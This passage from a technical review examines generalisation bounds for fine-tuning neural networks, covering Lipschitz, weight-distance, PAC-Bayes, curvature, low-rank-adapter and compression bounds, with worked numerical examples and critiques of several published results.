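A developer who can compute ε_test must also have the test labels, and so can measure the test loss directly. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a statistical bound for a case where most labels are missing. In active learning, a developer starts with a pool of *n* inputs, pays to have some of them labelled, and trains on those. Suppose every input in the pool is within *r* of a labelled one, and the network has zero loss on the labelled examples. With probability at least 1 − γ, the average loss on the pool is then at most

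$$r\,(\lambda_\ell + \lambda_\eta B k) + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

Here *B* is the largest possible loss, *k* is the number of classes, λ_ℓ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the input, and λ_η is the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities. With *r* = 0.01, λ_ℓ = 2, λ_η = 1, *B* = 1, γ = 5%, ten classes and 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.12 + 0.012 ≈ 0.13.

The radius *r* serves the same role as ε_test, but it measures only distances between inputs. To account for labels, the proof assumes that nearby inputs have similar class probabilities. The actual labels are random draws from those probabilities. Equilbey points out that zero training loss is not enough for the proof when labels are noisy, because a network can perfectly fit the one training label at an input, but the next example at the same input may have a different label.

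The assumption about class probabilities is also demanding. If every input has one certain label, the probability of a class jumps from 0 to 1 between the closest two inputs with different labels. If these are a distance Δ apart, λ_η is at least 1/Δ, and Equilbey shows that the bound can be below *B* only if *r* is less than Δ/*k*. But whenever *r* is less than Δ, copying the label of the nearest labelled input already classifies the whole pool correctly. In Equilbey's experiments on two sets of handwritten digits, the bounds that did not use the pool's labels were never informative, and a smaller radius did not consistently go with a smaller gap between pool loss and training loss.

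Theorem 7.1 has a similar limitation. For each test example, copying the label of the nearest fine-tuning example would give a squared error of at most ε_test². The theorem's bound on the network's error is at least 3ε_test², so it can never show that the network does better than copying. In speech denoising, for example, the nearest fine-tuning segment comes from a different sentence, so copying its clean version would produce the wrong words. The deviation ε_test is therefore presumably large, and so is the bound, however well the network removes noise.

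### Fit against sensitivity

Theorem 7.1 does show how fine-tuning could lower the loss on the fine-tuning data and still make the network worse. Fine-tuning usually reduces *L*(*g*), but it can increase Lip(*g*). With *E* for the fixed early layers, the rules for products and sums of Lipschitz constants give

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g) \;\le\; \mathrm{Lip}(E)\,\big(\mathrm{Lip}(F)+\mathrm{Lip}(\delta F)\big),$$

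and, when the sets are equal in size and no test examples share a neighbour,

$$L_{\text{test}}(g) \;\le\; 3\Big(1+\mathrm{Lip}(E)^2\big(\mathrm{Lip}(F)+\mathrm{Lip}(\delta F)\big)^2\Big)\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2 + 3L(g).$$

The early layers amplify the effect of a change in the later ones. If Lip(*E*) is 8, Lip(*F*) is 2 and Lip(δ*F*) is 0.5, the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant rises from 16 to 20, and its square from 256 to 400. With ε_test = 0.01, fine-tuning has to reduce the loss by more than 144 × 0.0001 = 0.0144 to lower the bound on test error. With ε_test = 0.1, the required reduction is 1.44.

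Using Lip(*g*) itself is more accurate, because fine-tuning can also make a network less steep. Changing 2*x* to 1.8*x* reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1.8, whereas the sum rule only limits it to 2.2. The proof of Theorem 7.1 applies to any network, including the pretrained one. Subtracting the bound for *g* from the bound for *f* shows that fine-tuning lowers the bound only if

$$\tilde L(f) - L(g) \;>\; \big(\mathrm{Lip}(g)^2-\mathrm{Lip}(f)^2\big)\,\varepsilon_{\text{test}}^2,$$

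where *L̃*(*f*) is the pretrained network's loss on the fine-tuning data.

Suppose the pretrained network is again *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, with fine-tuning inputs 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1, test inputs 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, and new labels that follow 2.2*x*. The pretrained network has a loss of 0.021 on the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning it to *g*(*x*) = 2.2*x* reduces the loss to zero. Each test example differs from the corresponding fine-tuning example by 0.1 in the input and 0.22 in the label, so ε_test² is 0.0584. The required fall in loss is (4.84 − 4) × 0.0584 ≈ 0.049, more than twice the actual fall. The bound therefore rises from 0.94 to 1.02, although fine-tuning removes all the test error.

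If the new labels follow 3*x*, the loss falls by 0.527, more than the required (9 − 4) × 0.1 = 0.5, so fine-tuning now lowers the bound. The table adds a steeper rule and a case with a recording error. In the error case, the true rule is still 2*x*, but the fine-tuning label at 0.6 is 1.7 instead of 1.2. The fine-tuned network joins the three fine-tuning points with straight lines of slope 3 and 1, and continues the second line beyond 1.1.

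| Fine-tuning labels | Fall in fine-tuning loss | Fall needed | Test loss before | Test loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2*x* | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 3*x* | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.657 | 0 |
| 5*x* | 4.74 | 5.46 | 5.91 | 0 |
| 2*x*, one label 0.5 too high | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.060 |

The comparison of bounds is right for 3*x* and for the recording error, where fitting the wrong label makes the network steeper and increases the test loss. It is wrong for 2.2*x* and 5*x*. For new slopes above 2, fine-tuning removes all the error but lowers the bound only between about 2.8 and 4.2. Just above 2, the fall in loss grows with the square of the difference in slope, so it is at first smaller than the amount that the extra steepness adds to the bound. At high slopes, that amount grows faster than the fall in loss, because a steeper rule increases both Lip(*g*) and the distances between labels.

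These wrong answers arise because the proof, like that of Theorem 3.5, ignores the signs of the error's parts. When the labels follow 2.2*x*, the output and the label both rise by 0.22 between neighbours, so the changes cancel exactly. But the bound also has to allow for a network whose output rises where the label falls. A test on held-back examples would therefore be a much more reliable way for a developer to decide whether to fine-tune than the inequality.

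The inequality correctly reflects that a larger change is safer when the fine-tuning data cover the test region closely. Moving the test inputs to within 0.05 of the fine-tuning inputs divides ε_test² by four and reduces the fall needed in the 2.2*x* example to 0.012, so fine-tuning then lowers the bound. Adding fine-tuning examples can reduce ε_test but never increase it, because each test example gains more possible neighbours.

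### The residue and the one-step update

The paper's practical method comes from the transferal residue *q*, the correction that the pretrained network needs on a new example. When the input changes, this network already predicts a change in the output. Tseng and colleagues call that predicted change a self-correction because it lets knowledge from the source data reduce the work left for fine-tuning.

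The self-correction can also be harmful. When a network is meant to sharpen blurred photographs, more blur in the input does not change the label, which is the sharp image. Any change in the network's output is then unwanted, and the residue is the correction needed to undo it, plus any pretraining error.

If the last layer is linear and fine-tuning changes only that layer, the best change has a direct formula. Put the features that enter the layer into a matrix *Z*, with one row per fine-tuning example, and the residues into a matrix *Q* in the same order. Fine-tuning then has to find the weight change Δ that minimises ‖*Z*Δ − *Q*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives *Z*ᵀ*Z*Δ = *Z*ᵀ*Q*, so

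$$\Delta = (Z^\top Z)^{-1}Z^\top Q.$$

In the 2.2*x* example, where the features are the inputs themselves, the formula gives

$$\Delta = \frac{0.1\times0.02+0.6\times0.12+1.1\times0.22}{0.1^2+0.6^2+1.1^2} = \frac{0.316}{1.58} = 0.2,$$

which changes the slope from 2 to 2.2 in one step. When the features don't determine a unique answer, for example because there are fewer examples than features, the inverse does not exist. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which Tseng and colleagues use, then selects the smallest weight change that minimises the loss.

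For a linear last layer, the self-correction is exact if it is computed from the features, so the matched source example cancels out of the residue, leaving *q* = *ỹ* − *f*(*x̃*). When the inverse exists, the old last-layer weights also cancel, and the update becomes an ordinary linear regression from the fixed features to the new labels. The source data then influence the result only through the early layers and any fixed bias.

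The update also does not account for the trade-off in Theorem 7.1. It minimises the fine-tuning loss over the last layer without limiting Lip(*g*). Ridge regression would limit the change by adding a penalty κ‖Δ‖² to the loss. In the example, κ = 0.5 would reduce Δ from 0.2 to 0.316/2.08 ≈ 0.15, which would make the network less steep but leave some fine-tuning error.

### The experiments

The experiments compare this one-step update with gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts weights in many small steps. In the simplest experiment, a small ReLU network learns the signal sin(5π*t*) from 2,000 points between −1 and 1. The new data imitate a recording from a poor device, with the signal amplified by a factor that rises from about 1.0 to 1.8 along its length and noise in both the inputs and the labels. Gradient descent ran for 12,000 passes through the data and took about 4 minutes,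 while the one-step update took about 3 seconds and reached a lower loss. Fine-tuning two layers reduced the loss further. The comparison uses the fine-tuning loss, so it shows that the update is a better optimiser in this setting but does not test performance on unseen data.

The speech experiments do use separate test data. The network has one recurrent layer of 300 units, which reads each recording forwards and backwards, followed by a fully connected output layer. Fine-tuning changes only the output layer. Tseng and colleagues measure the result with PESQ, a score for speech quality that runs from −0.5 to 4.5. The unprocessed noisy test speech scored 1.70. The one-step update did better than gradient descent for every number of fine-tuning segments they tried, and its advantage was largest when there were few.

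On speech from new speakers, Tseng and colleagues report an average PESQ of 1.82 before fine-tuning, 1.92 after gradient descent and 2.16 after the one-step update. With FullSubNet, a larger published network for speech enhancement, the scores were 2.28, 2.82 and 2.94. The one-step update again scored highest, but its lead over gradient descent halved from 0.24 to 0.12, and both methods raised FullSubNet's score by much more than that gap.

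Tseng and colleagues also tried matching the old and new speech data by optimal transport before computing the residues, and got similar results. This is expected if the matched source examples cancel out for a linear layer.

In the image experiment, a convolutional network learns to sharpen photographs blurred by a factor of 3 and then adapts to blurring by factors of 4 and 6. On the sample test images that Tseng and colleagues show, the one-step update with 256 patches gave sharper results than gradient descent with 16,384, measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio. The final paper's appendix adds image classification, including transfer between the handwritten-digit datasets MNIST and USPS.

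Theorem 7.1 does not explain why 256 patches were better than 64 times as many. If the larger set includes the smaller one, its ε_test can't be larger, so the difference would have to come from Lip(*g*) or from the fit. Poor optimisation is the more likely reason. With a linear last layer and squared error, gradient descent would eventually reach the same minimum loss as the direct formula on the same data. Its worse scores suggest it stopped well short of that minimum. A further comparison would be gradient descent run to convergence, or stopped early at a point chosen using held-out data.

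The one-step update loses its advantage when the output isn't linear in the adjustable parameters. In Tseng and colleagues' later experiment with a quantum circuit, it matched roughly the first 17 passes of gradient descent, which then continued to improve and overtook it.

### The unmeasured bound

Tseng and colleagues write that their experiments "validated our theory". The experiments do support the one-step update, but the paper's text and tables give no values for ε_data, ε_test, any Lipschitz constant or either bound. HHTseng's code repository, *Layer Variation Analysis for Transfer Learning*, lists scripts for pretraining, fine-tuning and comparing the two methods, but no script's name suggests that it measures these quantities. The later quantum paper doesn't report them either.

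The published formulas allow a rough estimate of the bound for the sine experiment. No old label exceeds 1, but some new labels are above 1.7, so ε_data is at least 0.7. The signal sin(5π*t*) has a maximum slope of 5π ≈ 15.7, and a network that fits it closely must be about as steep. Since Lip(*E*)·Lip(*F*) is at least Lip(*f*), the constant *C* in Theorem 3.5 is at least about 3 + 6 × 15.7² ≈ 1,480. The bound on the fine-tuning loss is therefore above 1,480 × 0.49 ≈ 725, while a network that outputs 0 for every input would have a loss of about 1.

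Theorem 7.1 does better here because it uses the distance from the fine-tuning data to the test data, and both could come from the same device. For a fine-tuned network with slope 15.7, the distance term is about 743·ε_test². Even with a perfect fit, the bound is below 1 only if every test example is within 0.037 of a fine-tuning example. This distance is smaller than the standard deviation of the random part of the input noise alone, which is 0.045.

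## Bounds based on how far the weights moved

The bounds in the last two sections compare each new example with its nearest old one, and they are informative only when the two nearly coincide. Another family of bounds depends on how far fine-tuning moved the weights. A good fit to the actual labels is weak evidence about new examples if fine-tuning could have fitted almost any labels. It is stronger evidence if the weights had to stay close to their pretrained values, because fine-tuning could then have produced fewer networks. Tseng and colleagues also limit the change that fine-tuning makes, but they do so through the slope of that change rather than through the weights.

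These bounds cover only the generalisation gap. They assume that the fine-tuning and test examples are independent draws from one distribution, so they leave out any shift between the two. They also leave out the source data. The bounds hold for any starting weights that don't depend on the fine-tuning examples, whether pretrained or random. Similarity between the source data and the fine-tuning data tightens the bounds only indirectly, by letting the network fit the new labels while moving its weights less.

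### Layer norms multiply and distances add

Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil prove a bound of this kind in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, using Rademacher complexity. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is the best correlation that any function in the class achieves with random signs attached to the *n* training inputs, averaged over all the ways the signs could fall:

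$$\widehat{\mathfrak{R}} = \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\sup_h \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big].$$

A class with one function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. If the functions take values between 0 and 1 and the class can match every pattern of signs, the complexity is 1/2. The standard bound in the first section adds twice the complexity to the training loss, so it is vacuous in the second case.

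The class here contains every network whose layers stay within set limits. The size of a weight matrix is its largest absolute row sum: add up the absolute values in each row and take the largest total. This is also the layer's Lipschitz constant if one measures inputs and outputs by their largest coordinate. Layer *j* has size at most *B*_j both before and after fine-tuning, and the difference between its old and new weights has size at most *D*_j. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network *g* in the class satisfies

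$$R(g) \le R_S(g) + \frac{4\sqrt{\log(2d)}\,c\,\rho\,C}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{j}\frac{D_j}{B_j}\Big)\prod_{j}2B_j + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

As before, *R*(*g*) is the expected loss and *R*_S(*g*) is the average training loss. There are *c* classes, and each input has *d* coordinates, none larger than *C*. The loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant ρ, and the activations have Lipschitz constant at most 1.

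The sum adds up how far each layer moved relative to its size. The product multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, with an extra factor of 2 per layer from a step the proof repeats at each layer. Suppose a network has three layers with *B*_j = 2 and *D*_j = 0.1, two classes, 100 input coordinates between −1 and 1, and ρ = 1. The sum is 0.15, the product is 4³ = 64, and the middle term is 177/√*n*. With 10,000 examples, the middle term is 1.77, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 3 million examples. With twenty such layers, the product is about 10¹², and getting the term below 1 takes more than 10²⁶ examples.

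Halving every distance halves the middle term, the same reduction as using four times as much data. If the weights don't move, the term is zero, as it should be, because the fine-tuning examples then had no influence on the network and are a fair test of it.

The choice of row sums matters for convolutional networks, where a layer applies one small filter at every position of an image. The layer's matrix repeats the filter's weights in row after row. A filter with nine weights of 0.1 has a row sum of 0.9 however large the image is. The matrix's Euclidean norm, the root of the sum of all squared entries, grows with the image, from 3 for 100 positions to 30 for 10,000. Gouk and colleagues also prove a bound with the Euclidean norm, but for each layer it includes an extra factor that grows with the image's resolution.

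### Capping the distance

Pretraining largely determines the product of norms, but a developer can control the distances. A method from Gouk and colleagues caps these distances after every training step. It subtracts the pretrained weights from the current ones, and in any row where the absolute changes add up to more than a limit, it scales the changes down until their sum equals the limit. Suppose the pretrained row is (1, 0), a step takes it to (1.4, 0.2), and the limit is 0.3. The changes add up to 0.6, so the method halves them, and the row becomes (1.2, 0.1).

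They tested this on two image networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned both networks on seven smaller datasets, including aircraft, flowers and pets. They compared caps with penalties, which add a multiple of the distance or its square to the training loss. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven datasets.

| Limit on movement | ResNet-101 | EfficientNetB0 |
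|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Penalty, Euclidean distance | 77.1% | 80.4% |
| Penalty, row-sum distance | 73.7% | 77.5% |
| Cap, Euclidean distance | 79.8% | 81.9% |
| Cap, row-sum distance | 80.9% | 84.0% |

The gains from capping are large. On the aircraft data, the row-sum cap raised the accuracy of ResNet-101 from 51.8% to 72.0%. The evidence for row sums in particular is weaker, because they did better than Euclidean distance with a cap but worse with a penalty. On the pets data, many layers ended training exactly at the cap, so it did limit how far their weights moved. Much tighter caps lowered accuracy on the pets data because the network could no longer fit it.

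These results support the advice to limit how far the weights move, but they don't support relying on the bound as a guarantee. Gouk and colleagues computed their bounds for a small network trained from random weights on handwritten digits. The row-sum bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the Euclidean one, but they judged both too loose even for choosing between models.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

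PAC-Bayes bounds replace the class of networks with two probability distributions over weights. The developer fixes the prior before seeing the training examples and chooses the posterior afterwards. With high probability, the expected loss of a network drawn from the posterior exceeds its average training loss by at most an amount that grows with KL/*n*, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. For fine-tuning, the natural prior is the pretrained weights plus Gaussian noise, and the posterior is the fine-tuned weights plus noise of the same distribution. If the weights moved by a vector *v* and the noise in each weight has variance *s*, the divergence is ‖*v*‖²/(2*s*). More noise reduces the divergence but also makes the network's predictions worse. The bound is therefore lowest for networks whose weights moved little and whose predictions stay accurate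 when noise is added to the weights.

Li and Zhang (2021), in *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks*, prove such a bound for fine-tuning with a Euclidean cap *D*_i on each layer. Its main term is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_i\prod_{j\ne i}(B_j+D_j)\Big)\sqrt{\sum_i D_i^2},$$

where *B*_j now limits the spectral norm of the pretrained layer. By the sum rule for Lipschitz constants, *B*_j + *D*_j limits the Lipschitz constant of the fine-tuned layer, so the product describes how much the other layers can amplify noise in layer *i*. The bound is still very loose. For three layers with *B*_j = 2, *D*_j = 0.1 and a width of 100, with inputs of norm at most 1, a loss of at most 1 and an allowance of 0.1 for the effect of the noise, the main term falls below 1 only with more than 13 million examples.

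Li and Zhang's measurements are more useful than the value of their bound. In a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on seven image datasets, the weights moved little compared with their original size, and the last layers moved much further than the early ones. They therefore let the cap on movement grow by a constant factor from each layer to the next. Combined with a procedure that corrects suspect labels using the network's own predictions, this cap improved accuracy by 1.76% on average over earlier methods, and by 3.56% when some labels were wrong.

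They also measured noise tolerance directly by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. The average training loss on a dataset of indoor scenes was then 1.11 for a network fine-tuned from pretrained weights and 2.51 for one trained from random weights. A product of layer norms is a crude, worst-case substitute for this measurement.

### Movement weighted by curvature

*Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (Ju, Li and Zhang, 2022) replaces the product of norms with the curvature of the loss. The Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in each direction.

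The formula is easiest to derive for one weight. If the loss has curvature *h*, noise of variance *s* raises it by about *hs*/2 on average. Adding the divergence term, *v*²/(2*ns*), gives a total cost of

$$\frac{hs}{2}+\frac{v^2}{2ns}.$$

As the noise increases, the first part grows and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when *s* = |*v*|/√(*nh*), where it equals √(*hv*²/*n*). For a whole layer, *hv*² becomes *v*ᵀ*Hv*.

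The theorem adds these costs over the layers. With probability at least 0.99,

$$R(g) \le (1+\epsilon)\,R_S(g) + (1+\epsilon)\sqrt{C}\,\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\max_{(x,y)} v_i^\top H_i^+ v_i}{n}} + O(n^{-3/4}),$$

where ε is a small constant, *C* is now the largest possible loss, *v*_i is the change in the weights of layer *i*, and the maximum is over all examples that could occur. *H*⁺ is the positive part of the Hessian, which keeps the directions where the loss curves upwards and sets the others to zero.

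Suppose the weights move by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100. Then *v*ᵀ*H*⁺*v* is 0.1² × 100 = 1. The same movement in a direction with curvature 1 gives 0.01. After dividing by *n* = 10,000 and taking the square root, the corresponding terms in the bound are 0.01 and 0.001. A bound based on distance alone would be the same for both movements. When the bound includes curvature, a large movement can add little to it if the loss is nearly flat in that direction.

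The proof has a weak point because a PAC-Bayes prior must not depend on the training examples, but the best noise level depends on *v*, which is a result of training. Ju and colleagues say that their solution for the noise does not vary with the training sample, which is hard to reconcile with its dependence on *v*. A developer could set the noise level in advance by capping how far the weights can move and bounding the curvature for every network within that cap. The theorem also requires smooth activations, so strictly it doesn't cover the ReLU networks they tested.

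### Agreement with measured gaps

Ju and colleagues fine-tuned networks with seven methods, including early stopping, distance caps and label smoothing, and plotted the curvature term against the measured generalisation gap. The two rise together and are similar in size. In one set of ResNet-50 runs, the gaps were roughly between 0.5 and 0.7 and the curvature term between 0.6 and 1.0. For the language model BERT-Base, the gaps were around 0.3 to 0.5 and the term was two to four times as large. This is good evidence that curvature along the path of fine-tuning is related to overfitting, though each comparison includes only seven methods.

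They also report that curvature predicts the effect of noise on the loss with an error of at most 3%. That figure is a ratio of summed squares over eleven noise levels, and individual predictions can be much worse. At the lowest noise level, the loss of a ResNet-50 rose by 0.39, but the predicted rise was 1.24.

For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their bound is 2.26. By their calculation, Gouk and colleagues' bound is about 10⁶⁹ for the same task, Li and Zhang's is about 10²⁷, and the lowest of the other earlier bounds is above a million. But 2.26 is still vacuous as a bound on the error rate, which can't exceed 1, and it is barely below the cross-entropy loss of a uniform guess among ten classes, log 10 ≈ 2.30. Their bound is 7.23 for CIFAR-100, where guessing gives a loss of 4.61, and 3.83 and 9.71 for BERT on two-class language tasks, where guessing gives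 0.69. They also took the maximum over both training and test examples, so a developer couldn't have computed these numbers before seeing the test set.

### Fine-tuning on wrong labels

The same work extends the bound to training labels that are sometimes wrong. With two classes and 20% of the labels flipped at random, training on the loss 1.33ℓ(given label) − 0.33ℓ(other label) corrects for the flips on average. If the true class is A, the label is A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the average coefficient of ℓ(A) is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, and that of ℓ(B) is 0.2 × 1.33 − 0.8 × 0.33 = 0. The correction makes individual losses larger and more variable, which increases the sampling term. With 40% of labels flipped, the coefficients in the training loss become 3 and −2.

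Ju and colleagues combine this corrected loss with a cap on each layer's movement. On six image-classification tasks where 35% to 63% of the automatically generated labels were wrong, the combination was 3.26% more accurate on average than earlier methods. Most of this gain comes from the cap. Average accuracy was 65.2% with the corrected loss alone, 68.1% with the cap alone and 68.8% with both. On one of the tasks, the method also made the curvature term several times smaller than five other fine-tuning methods did. That fits the theory, although a cap that shortens *v* would shrink the term even if curvature did not affect accuracy.

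### Low-rank adapters

Developers now often fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each large weight matrix *W* and adds a product *BA* of two thin matrices, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. The change has rank at most *r*, so it can affect the layer's output in at most *r* independent directions. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with *r* = 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

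Low rank doesn't mean little movement, since a rank-one change can be as large as one likes. Bounds for adapters therefore need a further restriction, such as a limit on the size of the entries. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters*, use one together with a common variant in which one of the two factors stays at its random initial values. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every network that such fine-tuning could produce is at most

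$$4\min\Big\{1,\;6\sqrt{\frac{qA}{n}}\Big\}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log\big(2/(1-\sqrt{1-\delta})\big)}{n}},\qquad A=(cT+1)\log(2R+2R_0).$$

In this formula, *q* is the number of trainable entries, which is proportional to *r*; *T* is the network's depth; and *c* is a constant. *R*₀ is the size of the largest pretrained weight, and *R* depends on the limit on the trainable entries and the scale of the random ones.

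The proof limits how fast the network's output can change as the adapter's entries change. This Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with depth, since later layers amplify changes in earlier ones, but the bound contains only its logarithm. Suppose the constant is *K* and each of the *q* entries lies between −1 and 1. A grid with 100*K* steps per entry is then fine enough to determine the output to within 0.01, and it contains (100*K*)^*q* networks. The complexity of the class depends on the logarithm of that number, *q* log(100*K*). Raising *K* from 8 to a million multiplies this logarithm by less than 3, but it would multiply the main term in the bound from Gouk and colleagues by more than 100,000.

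Even so, the new bound needs a great deal of data. A rank-8 adapter on one 4,096-wide layer, with one factor frozen, has 32,768 trainable entries. With *A* as small as 1, the main term falls below 1 only when there are more than 19 million examples.

Kratsios and colleagues fine-tuned the image-and-text model CLIP with adapters of different ranks. The gap generally grew with the rank, but more slowly than the √*r* in the bound. They also announce a matching lower bound of order 1/√*n*, which is roughly 0.01 for 10,000 examples. However, the theorem as printed shows only that the gap is likely to exceed 1/*n*, which is 0.0001 for the same number of examples.

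### A cap on the trace norm

Restricting the size of the whole change leads to a different bound. The trace norm of a matrix is the sum of its singular values, and ordinary weight decay on both factors of an adapter amounts to a penalty on it. Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, show that if the change to one layer has trace norm at most *D*, the gap is at most

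$$\frac{2\sqrt2\,\rho K D}{n}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|EH^\top\|_2$$

plus the usual sampling term. Here *H* holds the features that enter the layer (not the Hessian), *E* is a matrix of random signs, and *K* is the Lipschitz constant of the frozen layers that come after the adapter. The norm of *EH*ᵀ typically grows like √*n*, so the bound shrinks like 1/√*n*. The rank does not appear.

This bound depends directly on the Lipschitz constant *K*. Suppose *n* is 10,000, ρ is 1, *D* is 0.5 and the average norm of *EH*ᵀ is 200. If the adapter sits near the output and *K* is 8, the expression is 0.23. If seven more layers with constant 2 come after it, *K* is 1,024 and the expression is 29. Adapting late layers therefore gives a much better guarantee. *K* only has to hold for the activations that the cap allows, so it may be much smaller than a constant that holds for all inputs. In their experiments, Nguyen-Chi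 and colleagues test their predictions about which rank is sufficient but do not evaluate the bound.

### Counting the bits in an adapter

Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA*, compare adapters by how much information they can store about the training data. If storing the trained entries takes *b* bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap, averaged over training sets, is at most

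$$\sqrt{\frac{b\,\ln 2}{2n}}$$

plus a correction. Freezing one factor of a square adapter halves *b* and so divides this term by √2. They also propose a sparse variant, in which the frozen factor simply selects *r* columns of the weight matrix to train. It stores as many numbers as a randomly frozen factor does, so it has the same bound.

Measured gaps don't follow this order closely. For Llama3-8B on a reasoning task, the gap was 2.66 with both factors trained and 2.90 with one frozen. For GPT-2 Small, the gaps were 0.193 and 0.183 respectively. The sparse variant had a smaller gap than the random one for a small vision model (0.020 against 0.072) but a larger gap for a language model (0.067 against 0.033).

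The correction is built from products of layer norms and does not shrink with more data. For three layers with pretrained norms of 2 and changes of norm 0.1, it is about 2 × (2.1³ − 0.1³) ≈ 18.5, which makes the bound vacuous at any sample size. The correction also seems unnecessary, because if the pretrained weights don't depend on the fine-tuning data, they are constants, and the bit-counting argument already covers the whole network.

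At 32 bits per entry, the rank-8 adapter for one 4,096-wide layer takes 2.1 million bits. With 10,000 examples, the formula without the correction gives a limit of 8.5 on the gap. Reducing that limit to 0.1 would require compressing the adapter to 288 bits.

### Which bounds for language models are non-vacuous

Researchers have obtained non-vacuous bounds for large language models by compressing the models. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, credit Lotfi and colleagues with the first such bounds at this scale, in 2024. Those bounds cover the next-token prediction loss of versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA2 that Lotfi and colleagues had fine-tuned, rounded to low precision and compressed.

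Than and Phan object that such a guarantee covers the compressed model and not the original. They propose a bound for unmodified networks, which divides the space of examples into regions and counts the training examples in each. For a large vision model with a validation error of 0.2, the bound is 0.3. But the terms they add to the training error depend only on the counts, not on the network or how it was trained. A network that memorised the training images and got everything else wrong would have a training error of 0 and therefore a bound of at most 0.3, but its true error would be 1. So the theorem can't hold for every trained network, although they state it that way. It would need either to count only examples that weren't used in training, or to include a term for how much the network could have learned from the training examples, such as weight movement, curvature or bits.

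The objection about compression matters less if the developer deploys the compressed model itself. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for judges, language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing safety model and train a very small adapter. The smallest version has one trainable number per layer, which they round to −*s*, 0 or *s*. Storing these values for the 32 layers of Llama-Guard-3-8B takes 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale *s* for each layer would add 512 bits, so they use one scale for the whole network, which makes the total 80 bits instead of 576.

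Their prior gives a judge with a description of *b* bits a probability of roughly 2^(−*b*), so the divergence is about *b* ln 2. With probability at least 1 − β, the true error *R* then satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(R_S\,\|\,R)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\Big(b'\ln 2+\ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}\Big),$$

where *b*′ is *b* plus a few bits that record the description's length, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with those error rates. Suppose a judge has a training error of 10% on 5,000 examples, and β is 5%. With 80 bits, the bound on its true error is 15.8%. With 576 bits it is 26.4%, and with millions of bits it is close to 100%. No Lipschitz constant appears, because the argument counts possible judges and never asks how much their outputs differ.

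Lamb and colleagues tested five safety models on four benchmarks. Small adapters gave non-vacuous and often tight bounds, both for the error rate and for a score that also measures how well the predicted probabilities match the outcomes. The single shared scale gave the lowest bound in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. Adapter size affected the bound more than the size of the underlying model did, so these bounds suit large models that need only slight adjustment.

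A held-out test set can still give a tighter guarantee. If the developer kept back 1,000 of the 5,000 examples, the true error would be within 4 points of the held-out error with 95% probability, compared with a margin of 5.8 points in the 80-bit example. But the compression bound lets the developer train on every labelled example, which matters when labels are scarce.

The bound holds only if the underlying safety model was not trained on the certification examples, and this may be hard to confirm for a public benchmark. The monitored model, its settings and the mix of prompts must also stay the same after deployment. If users begin to send different prompts, the developer must recompute the bound with labelled examples from the new distribution.

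## When moving further helps and when it hurts

The sampling terms of the last section grow with how far fine-tuning moves the weights, so they are smallest for a network that hardly changes. But such a network may not fit the new data. An appendix to *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* bounds the loss from moving too little. Moving the weights can also do harm apart from increasing the sampling terms. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, prove that adapting every layer can be worse than adapting only the last one when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data.

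### A limit on movement

Let *P* be the distribution of the source data and *Q* that of the fine-tuning data. For a network with weights θ, let *R*_P(θ) and *R*_Q(θ) be the expected losses under *P* and *Q*, and let θ_P and θ_Q be the weights that minimise them. The theorem assumes that pretraining found θ_P exactly. Fine-tuning then picks the weights with the lowest training loss among those within a distance *r* of θ_P. If θ_Q is farther than *r* from θ_P, some excess loss, called the bias, can remain however many examples the developer collects.

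How far away θ_Q can be depends on the total variation TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss of a fixed network differs by at most TV between *P* and *Q*. Since θ_Q is at least as good as θ_P on *Q*,

$$R_P(\theta_Q)\le R_Q(\theta_Q)+\mathrm{TV}\le R_Q(\theta_P)+\mathrm{TV}\le R_P(\theta_P)+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

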